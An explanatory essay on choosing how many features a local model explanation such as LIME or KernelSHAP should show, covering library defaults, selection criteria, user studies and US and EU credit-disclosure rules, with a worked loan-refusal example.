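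Approximating the shortest list is hard too. For trees and networks with d features, guaranteeing a list within a factor of d^(1−ε) of the shortest is NP-hard for any ε above zero. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 63. These are worst-case results, so a fast method could still find near-shortest lists on ordinary inputs.

Fidelity error is easier to work with, but the upper bound it gives on an anchored surrogate's relevance error is too loose to use as a stopping rule. For the exact solver's five weights on the Adult data, the bound is about 0.73. A tool would do better to estimate relevance directly, by generating neighbours that match the list and counting how many get a different output.

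### Fixed prices in software

Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, uses a fixed penalty by default. Its source code fits the LIME surrogate with scikit-learn's Lasso at α = 0.01 and does not refit the weights. It also keeps each feature with probability one half, as in the example above, and its default proximity weights are nearly uniform. Captum would therefore show all six words of the unequal model, with each weight about 0.04 too small. The largest would fall only from 0.40 to 0.36, but the two smallest would fall from 0.05 to 0.01.

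The effect of a fixed penalty depends on the units of the model's output. If the same model returned percentages instead of probabilities, every weight would be 100 times larger, and a penalty of 0.01 would exclude almost no features. Switching from a network's probabilities to its raw scores may therefore change the number of features shown.

Captum's web page *LIME* gives the default penalty as 1.0, not 0.01. With a penalty of 1.0, a model that returns probabilities would get an explanation with no features, because the covariance between a yes-or-no feature and an output between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The page also uses an older name for the setting that controls the number of samples, so it probably describes an earlier version. Users can avoid relying on either default by setting the penalty themselves.

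Captum's default of 25 samples is a bigger concern. Suppose the best linear surrogate for the unequal model has an R² of 0.70. With 25 samples, the chance covariance between an irrelevant word and the remaining error is typically about 0.017, which is higher than the penalty, so irrelevant words could easily join the list. With 5,000 samples, it is typically about 0.001. Captum returns the weights but not R², so users have to calculate the fit themselves.

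In the R package iml, the user sets the number of features, according to the R Project's help pages. ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes another R package, which uses a Lasso surrogate and chooses the penalty by cross-validation. The software fits the surrogate to part of the samples at various penalties and keeps the penalty whose fit best predicts the rest.

### What AIC and BIC are for

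KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME in the SHAP package, has an "l1_reg" setting that can be a fixed number of features, a fixed L1 penalty, or one of two statistical rules, AIC or BIC.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores each candidate surrogate as n · ln(mean squared error) + 2K, where n is the number of samples, and picks the one with the lowest score. It is meant to find the surrogate that would best predict new samples.

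BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces the 2K in AIC with K · ln(n), so its penalty per feature is larger than AIC's when there are at least eight samples. It is designed to select the set of features that most probably produced the data.

Under either rule, a feature has to remove a minimum share of the remaining error to join the surrogate. That minimum is roughly 2/n for AIC and ln(n)/n for BIC:

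| Samples | Minimum share, AIC | Minimum share, BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 4.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0014% |

If the best linear surrogate for the unequal model has an R² of 0.70, BIC would typically keep four words with 100 samples, because the two words with the smallest weights each remove only about 2% of the remaining error. With 5,000 samples, BIC would keep all six. If the model also used a seventh word with a weight of 0.01, BIC would typically leave it out at 5,000 samples and include it at 20,000, while AIC would typically include it at 5,000.

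AIC and BIC help researchers with limited data avoid mistaking chance patterns for real effects. But LIME and KernelSHAP can always generate more data, and with unlimited samples AIC and BIC admit every feature that improves the linear fit, however slightly. The number of features they select can therefore change with the sample size, even when the model and the reader stay the same. Cross-validation has the same limitation. These rules can still give a useful upper limit on K, since a chart shouldn't include features that the software can't distinguish from noise.

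SHAP no longer uses AIC by default. Before version 0.47.0, the default setting, "auto", used AIC if the software had tried less than 20% of the possible feature combinations and otherwise made no selection. With the default number of samples, AIC applied to models with 14 or more features. The default is now a fixed ten features, the same as in the lime package.

Not all other libraries have made the same change. The documentation of RAPIDS, a set of data-analysis libraries for graphics cards, still lists "auto" as the default for its version of KernelSHAP, and Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide includes "auto" among the options. It is safer to set this option explicitly when comparing explanations from different libraries, or from before and after an upgrade.

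Fixing the number of features can also inflate the values in KernelSHAP, for a reason that doesn't apply to LIME. KernelSHAP's values for a case have to add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. If twenty features contribute 0.02 each, the total is 0.40. When the software keeps only ten of them, their values still have to total 0.40, so they average 0.04, twice what each feature contributes. Calculating all twenty values and then hiding ten would leave the other values correct, but they would no longer add up to 0.40. Koriche and colleagues left KernelSHAP out of their comparison partly because shortening its list of features breaks this requirement.

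### Counting how many features are enough

Shapash, another Python package, applies both a fixed-error rule and a fixed-K rule to a whole dataset. Its tutorial *Building confidence on explainability methods* describes "compacity" charts, which show how many features each case needs to reach a chosen level of approximation (90% by default) and what level a chosen number of features (five by default) reaches. In the tutorial's example, four features are enough to reach the default level in 94% of cases. A team could use these charts to choose a limit and find out how often it will be too low, but the charts don't set K for any single explanation.

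In *Reference for the metrics* on GitHub, a developer explains the calculation and says the team created the metric for the package and did not base it on a research paper. For each case, the code adds up feature contributions, largest first, and stops when the running total is close enough to the full total.

That rule can stop too early when contributions cancel. If three features contribute 0.30, 0.20 and −0.20, the full total is 0.30, so the code stops after one feature even though the other two matter a good deal. It can also stop too late in regression, where the tolerance is a percentage of the full total. That total is close to zero when the prediction is nearly average, so an apartment with an ordinary price could need almost every feature. A rule based on R² avoids both problems because it measures fit across the whole neighbourhood instead of using a single total.

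### Looking for an elbow

An elbow rule needs no target. It picks the K where the curve of fidelity against K bends, on the grounds that further features add little. A common version draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and picks the K where the curve is furthest above the line.

The position of the elbow depends on where the plot begins and ends. For the unequal model, the elbow is at K = 2 if the plot starts with no features and at K = 3 if it starts with one. If the text also contains 94 words that the model ignores, and the plot runs from 0 to 100 features, the elbow moves to K = 4, because the ignored words flatten the straight line joining the ends of the curve without improving the fit. For the twenty equal weights, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow, so in practice sampling noise would determine where the rule stopped.

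An elbow can also appear when the fit is poor. For example, a curve can bend sharply at three features and then level off at an R² of 0.20.

### Keeping the whole curve

Software can also keep the whole curve and leave the choice for later. Peltola plots explanatory power against the number of active pixels and shows explanations from several points along the curve. He describes choosing the smallest model that keeps enough explanatory power, but someone still has to judge how much is enough. For the misread 8, he shows an explanation with an explanatory power of 0.8, a little below the plateau. He adds that the compromise matters less for images than for text or medical measurements, because even a complicated explanation of an image is often easy to understand.

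*φ-Table* (2025) draws similar curves for a surrogate of a whole model, a regression table that explains a random forest with three, five or seven features. Fidelity usually rose with more features, and the largest gain was often between three and five. On two datasets, Bike and CCS, longer tables fitted better but made individual weights more ambiguous or more variable. On another, CAH, they made the weights more precise. The paper treats the number of features as a choice about interpretation and recommends checking uncertainty and stability alongside fidelity.

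*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) compared explainers' fidelity curves on classifiers that can give one item several labels. Fidelity rose steadily for White's own method, FLEX, as the number of features per label grew, while for Lasso and decision-tree explainers it could peak and then fall. But White scored FLEX on the data used to fit it and the other two on new data, which makes a late decline less likely for FLEX. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FLEX is less affected by a badly chosen K. Because scoring on the fitting data can hide a decline, it seems better to draw any such curve from new samples, which for LIME only takes more queries to the model.

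*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that returns a set of explanations instead of one. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other improves accuracy or explainability without worsening the other measure. The explanations are decision trees that approximate a whole model. A time-limited search proposes candidate trees. A logic solver then checks whether a better tree exists within a chosen distance of each candidate on the two measures, and if one does, the software replaces the candidate. On several benchmarks, the results came close to those of slower methods that guarantee the best trade-offs overall. The method also produced answers on larger problems where an earlier approach found none.

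For a linear surrogate, this idea narrows the choice much less. At each K, only the most accurate surrogate can be Pareto-optimal, but every K has a Pareto-optimal surrogate as long as each added feature improves the fit. The model with twenty equal weights would have 21 Pareto-optimal lengths, from zero to twenty features, and someone would still have to pick one.

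## Who should decide how many features an explanation shows?

Developers, readers and regulators could each set the feature budget, K. They are unlikely to agree on a number, because people who read the same explanation for different purposes need different features from it.

### One refused loan, three readers

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant by adding up points for eleven features and approves everyone with at least 600 points. Because the score is a sum, a linear explanation with all eleven features would be exact. One applicant scores 570. The table compares this applicant's points with the averages for people who only just passed, assuming those people score 600.

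| Feature | Difference in points | Can the applicant change it within months? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment last year | −22 | No |
| Income | +18 | – |
| Share of credit limit in use | −16 | Yes |
| Savings | +14 | – |
| Length of employment | −10 | No |
| Recent credit applications | −8 | Yes |
| Postcode | −7 | No |
| Years at current address | +7 | – |
| Size of the loan requested | −6 | Yes |
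| Age of oldest account | −5 | No |
| Home ownership | +5 | – |

The applicant wants to know what to do next. The four features that lowered the score most were the missed payment, credit use, length of employment and recent credit applications, which together account for 56 of the 74 points lost. The applicant can only wait for the missed payment and the short employment to improve. Bringing credit use and recent applications into line with people who just passed would raise the score by 24 points to 594, still six points short of approval. Asking for a smaller loan would add those six points, but a list of four reasons leaves out loan size because it ranks sixth among the features that count against the applicant.

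The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the model, so the applicant's strengths matter too. The five largest effects in either direction are the missed payment, income, credit use, savings and length of employment. They add up to −16, so the officer's chart also needs a line for the other six features, which bring the total to −30. If the officer finds that the missed payment was a clerical error, the chart could show that correcting it would raise the score to about 592, which is still too low for approval.

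An auditor wants to know whether postcode affects decisions, since it can be a proxy for ethnicity. Postcode appears in neither of the shorter lists, but it can still decide a case. An applicant with the same postcode and 25 more points elsewhere would score 595 and fail, but would pass without the seven points lost to postcode. The auditor therefore needs to see postcode's effect for every applicant, wherever it ranks.

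Giving all three readers the same K would not solve this. The applicant needs to see credit use, recent applications and loan size. With K set to three, the explanation would show the three largest effects, which are the missed payment, income and credit use, and leave out recent applications and loan size. Setting K to eleven would include everything, but the applicant would then have to work out which three rows to act on.

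Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, suggest choosing features according to the reader's purpose. They would ask loan officers which features matter most for judging risk, auditors which could make predictions unfair, and applicants which they could most easily change. For engineers looking for faults, they would highlight features the model should not be using. Their experiments used film reviews, so they have not tested these proposals in lending.

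### The case for developers

Developers can check things that nobody else easily can. They can measure R² at each explanation length, see which features are correlated, and rerun an explanation to see whether two features keep swapping places at the cut-off. They can also test several lengths on users before releasing a tool. Someone also has to choose the default number of features.

In practice, the number of features is often a library default of ten that no one on the team has thought about. Developers who do think about it may have a stake in the number. For example, a lender that doesn't want to discuss postcodes could give the applicant described above four true reasons that don't mention postcode.

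Showing less can also make a system look better than it is. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is while the user types. Its linear model adds up weights for individual words. One version showed only the overall rating, on a gauge, and the other also coloured each word according to its weight. After 74 people had used both, nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said they liked it because it considered the whole context of their writing, which was wrong because both versions ran the same word-by-word model. One person preferred the gauge because the other version had marked "isolated", the word behind their most negative thought, as unimportant, a mistake the gauge also made but did not show.

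That study compared showing some word weights with showing none, so it does not show that five rows make a model look better than ten do. But it does give another reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys, because a developer who chose K by asking users which version they liked could choose the one that best hides the model's errors.

### The case for readers

Readers know what they are trying to do, how much time they have and what they already understand. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that a model diagnosed flu because the patient had sneezing and a headache, although the absence of fatigue counted against it. Those three symptoms may be enough for a doctor who agrees with the diagnosis, but one who doubts it may want to see everything in the patient's history that affected the result.

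The main objection is that readers can't judge what the explanation leaves out. If the refused applicant asks for four reasons, those four won't show that a smaller loan would make the difference.

People's preferences also change once they have used an explanation. Before trying Springer and Whittaker's page, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred it and 37 preferred the gauge. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Someone who chooses K before seeing any explanations may therefore choose badly.

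#### Asking for more, one step at a time

Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students and got usable recordings from 10. Half of the students saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button. Several students said they wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Four thought the colours contradicted the overall rating, in some cases because they had counted green and red words and overlooked that one strong word can outweigh several weak ones. But one student, who had already seen every coloured word, tried to press the button again and asked for bullet points on why the system worked as it did.

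Based on these reactions, Springer and Whittaker proposed a design they call progressive disclosure. The page would first show only the rating. Pressing the button once would show a sentence about how the system works, and pressing it again would show a few of the most influential words. Further presses would show the remaining words and details of the data or the model. They did not test this design. The best evidence for it comes from the later study of training-data explanations, in which people who received details in steps took in more information than those who received a summary.

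The first screen could show the refused applicant four reasons and a button that reveals the other seven features. This partly answers the objection about hidden features, because the applicant can see that there are more. But someone else still chooses what the first screen shows, and many people may never go past it. Springer and Whittaker observed that users form a simple theory of how a system works and question it only when something looks wrong, so an applicant who sees four plausible reasons has little cause to press the button.

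#### Letting readers say what is relevant

Lai and colleagues gave readers influence over which features stand out. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a language model that was right about 85% of the time on a standard test set. LIME picked the ten most important words in each review. A second, much simpler model predicted which of these a reader would consider irrelevant, and the software turned those words grey.

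In the first experiment, some of the 118 participants trained the second model themselves using ten sample reviews. One group wrote down the words they considered important, and another agreed or disagreed with the words LIME had picked. Both groups rated the AI as more useful than a control group did, but they found the study more mentally demanding and their judgments were no more accurate. People who reacted to LIME's list supplied 52 different words on average, while those who thought of their own supplied only 11, and the ten most popular of these were all positive. As a result, the software often greyed out "best" and "like". People who choose their own features can easily forget some that matter to them.

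The second experiment, with 161 people, used a single model of relevance for everybody, based on the majority view of earlier participants. When the reviews were selected at random, greying out words raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 31.5% of the time instead of 44.4%. But greying out words did not help significantly on the 20 reviews from the first experiment. Lai and colleagues think those reviews were unrepresentative, since participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of them.

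This is encouraging evidence for shorter lists that fit the reader's task, with two reservations. First, no group saw randomly chosen words greyed out, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing fewer coloured words. Second, people may have judged the reviews better without understanding the AI any better. When the AI was wrong, greying out words raised the share of coloured words that pointed to the right answer from 36% to 44%, and people could have benefited simply by following the colours. Participants said they understood the AI better, but the experiment did not test whether they did.

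A relevance filter would also be the wrong choice for someone looking for faults in the model. In the newsgroup example, it would probably have greyed out "Posting" and "Host", the words that revealed the classifier's fault. Lai and colleagues recognise this conflict between selecting features and staying faithful to the model, which is one reason they greyed words out instead of removing them. For tasks such as debugging, they suggest keeping the original explanation and highlighting parts of it.

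#### Sorting readers into types

Software could also adapt explanations to a few kinds of reader, so that readers don't have to adjust anything themselves. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) built a system with profiles for machine learning engineers, domain experts and people with no technical background. For each case, the system chooses between SHAP, LIME and Anchors, and a language model then describes the result in terms that suit the profile.

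Corrales and colleagues tested the system on two medical datasets, with 13 and 16 features. By their measure of complexity, LIME's explanations averaged four to five features and SHAP's about eight. They don't break these figures down by profile, so it is unclear whether an engineer and a patient would see different numbers of features or just different wording. They also had a language model fill in the satisfaction survey. Its scores hardly differed between profiles, but they don't measure what real engineers, doctors or patients would want. Corrales and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

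### The case for regulators

Regulators have the strongest claim to set the number of features when the person affected has no say. An applicant who is refused a loan did not choose the lender's software and can't inspect the model, and the lender has little commercial reason to give a good explanation to someone it has turned away. The objection to a legal limit is that regulators have to set it before they see the case, and a number of features that suits one refusal may not suit the next.

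Some rules in existing laws limit the length of an explanation, while others require it to be accurate, and the two can conflict.

#### Rules about length

The firmest limit applies to credit scores in the United States. When people ask a credit reporting agency for their score, the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the agency to list the key factors that lowered it, up to four. The number of recent enquiries about the person's credit can be listed as a fifth. Under another section of the U.S. Code, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must also send them the score it used and the key factors.

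The Act defines key factors as "all relevant elements or reasons" that lowered the score, listed in order of their effect. If six factors lowered the score, the agency can't list them all and stay within the limit.

The rule for a lender's own reasons is looser. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It offers no evidence for that figure. Some lenders have mistaken the advice for a limit. *Adverse Action Notices*, a post from the compliance training firm Bankers Compliance, reports that the firm's staff still occasionally meet institutions that think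 they can't give more than four.

A refused applicant may therefore receive two lists, one explaining the credit score and one explaining the lender's decision. The CFPB says the list for the score can't replace the list for the decision.

#### Rules about accuracy

Regulation B is much stricter about accuracy than about length. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name the bankruptcy.

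This could rule out some LIME explanations that fit the model well. In the earlier lending example, the best one-feature surrogate used the applicant's credit limit, which the model did not use. A lender that gave "credit limit" as its reason would be naming a factor it had not scored. The features with the largest LIME weights also include some that helped the applicant, such as income and savings in this example, and these can't be reasons for a refusal.

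A legally adequate reason can still be less informative than a row in a LIME chart. The lender may write "length of residence" and does not have to say that the period was too short or how much the factor mattered.

The commentary also gives lenders some choice in how they select the reasons. One acceptable method picks the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, as in the table above. Another compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. Suppose this second average is three points higher for postcode and the same for every other feature. The refused applicant then falls ten points below the average for postcode instead of seven, and postcode replaces recent credit applications among the top four. Both lists follow an approved method, but the applicant would learn about the use of postcodes only from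 the second. Lenders may use other methods, which would include LIME, if the results are substantially similar to those of either approved method.

Under a 2022 CFPB circular, lenders could not use a model so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Under a second circular, they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused someone, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B or its commentary, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons.

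In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as scoring postcodes, has worse effects on a protected group. An auditor checking compliance with that Act alone would now have less reason to compare outcomes between groups, and would look instead for deliberate discrimination, which no list of features can reveal because it cannot show what a lender intended. The rule's future is uncertain, because the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

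Colorado is moving towards longer disclosures. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). The refused applicant would then see the data for all eleven features and could spot a missed payment recorded by mistake. But the data would not show which features mattered, so the applicant would still need the reasons for the refusal.

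#### The European approach

European Union law requires short explanations but does not specify how many features they should show. In the leading case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data.

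The court required the explanation to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard. It may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

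The court therefore asked for explanations that are both brief and accurate, and left others to decide how many features to show. A full list of weights for hundreds of features would probably fail because it would be unintelligible. A list of four could also fail if it misrepresented how the agency had reached its result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a system, such as a lender. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The phrase "main elements", like "principal reasons" in Regulation B, allows an explanation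 to be selective but doesn't limit how many elements it can include. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed.

### When four reasons cannot be faithful

Four reasons cover 76% of the points lost by the applicant who scored 570. If another applicant lost three points on each of twenty features, any four reasons would cover only 20% of the points lost, as in the earlier model with twenty equal weights.

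Under Regulation B, the lender could list all twenty factors, because the limit of four is only advice. It is less clear whether the lender would have to, since the commentary does not explain what counts as a principal reason when every factor matters equally. The limit in the Fair Credit Reporting Act would force a credit agency in the same position to leave out at least fifteen of the twenty, even though each counted against the applicant as much as the ones it listed.

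The lender could merge the twenty features into a few broad reasons, such as "credit history". That would shorten the letter, but Regulation B requires specific reasons, and the applicant would not know what to correct. Adding a sentence such as "These four reasons account for 20% of the points you lost" would be more honest. Neither of the US rules requires such a sentence, but it would warn applicants that fixing the four listed problems might not be enough.

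Regulators could also replace the fixed number of reasons with a rule that the reasons cover a minimum share of the points lost. If that share were three quarters, the first applicant would get four reasons and the second would get fifteen. Few people could do much with fifteen reasons, but the list would accurately reflect how the model works. A lender that found such letters unacceptable would have to consider a simpler model, which might be less accurate.

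An explanation of what would change the decision can sometimes be short even when a list of the reasons for it must be long. If the second applicant's strengths leave them only nine points below the pass mark, improving any three of the twenty features would be enough. Telling the applicant this is close to what the EU court suggested, and it would help them more than four arbitrary reasons. It would not help an auditor, who needs to know about the other seventeen features.

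Regulators, developers and readers should therefore share the decision. Regulators should require accurate reasons and a statement of how much the list leaves out, because refused applicants can't enforce either. Developers can then choose how many features to show first and test that choice on the people who will use the explanation, and readers can ask for more. The applicant with 570 points, for example, could get a letter with four reasons, a note that they cover 76% of the points lost, and a link to the other seven features and the changes that would lead to approval. The auditor should have access to the model, because a letter to one applicant can't show how the lender treats others.
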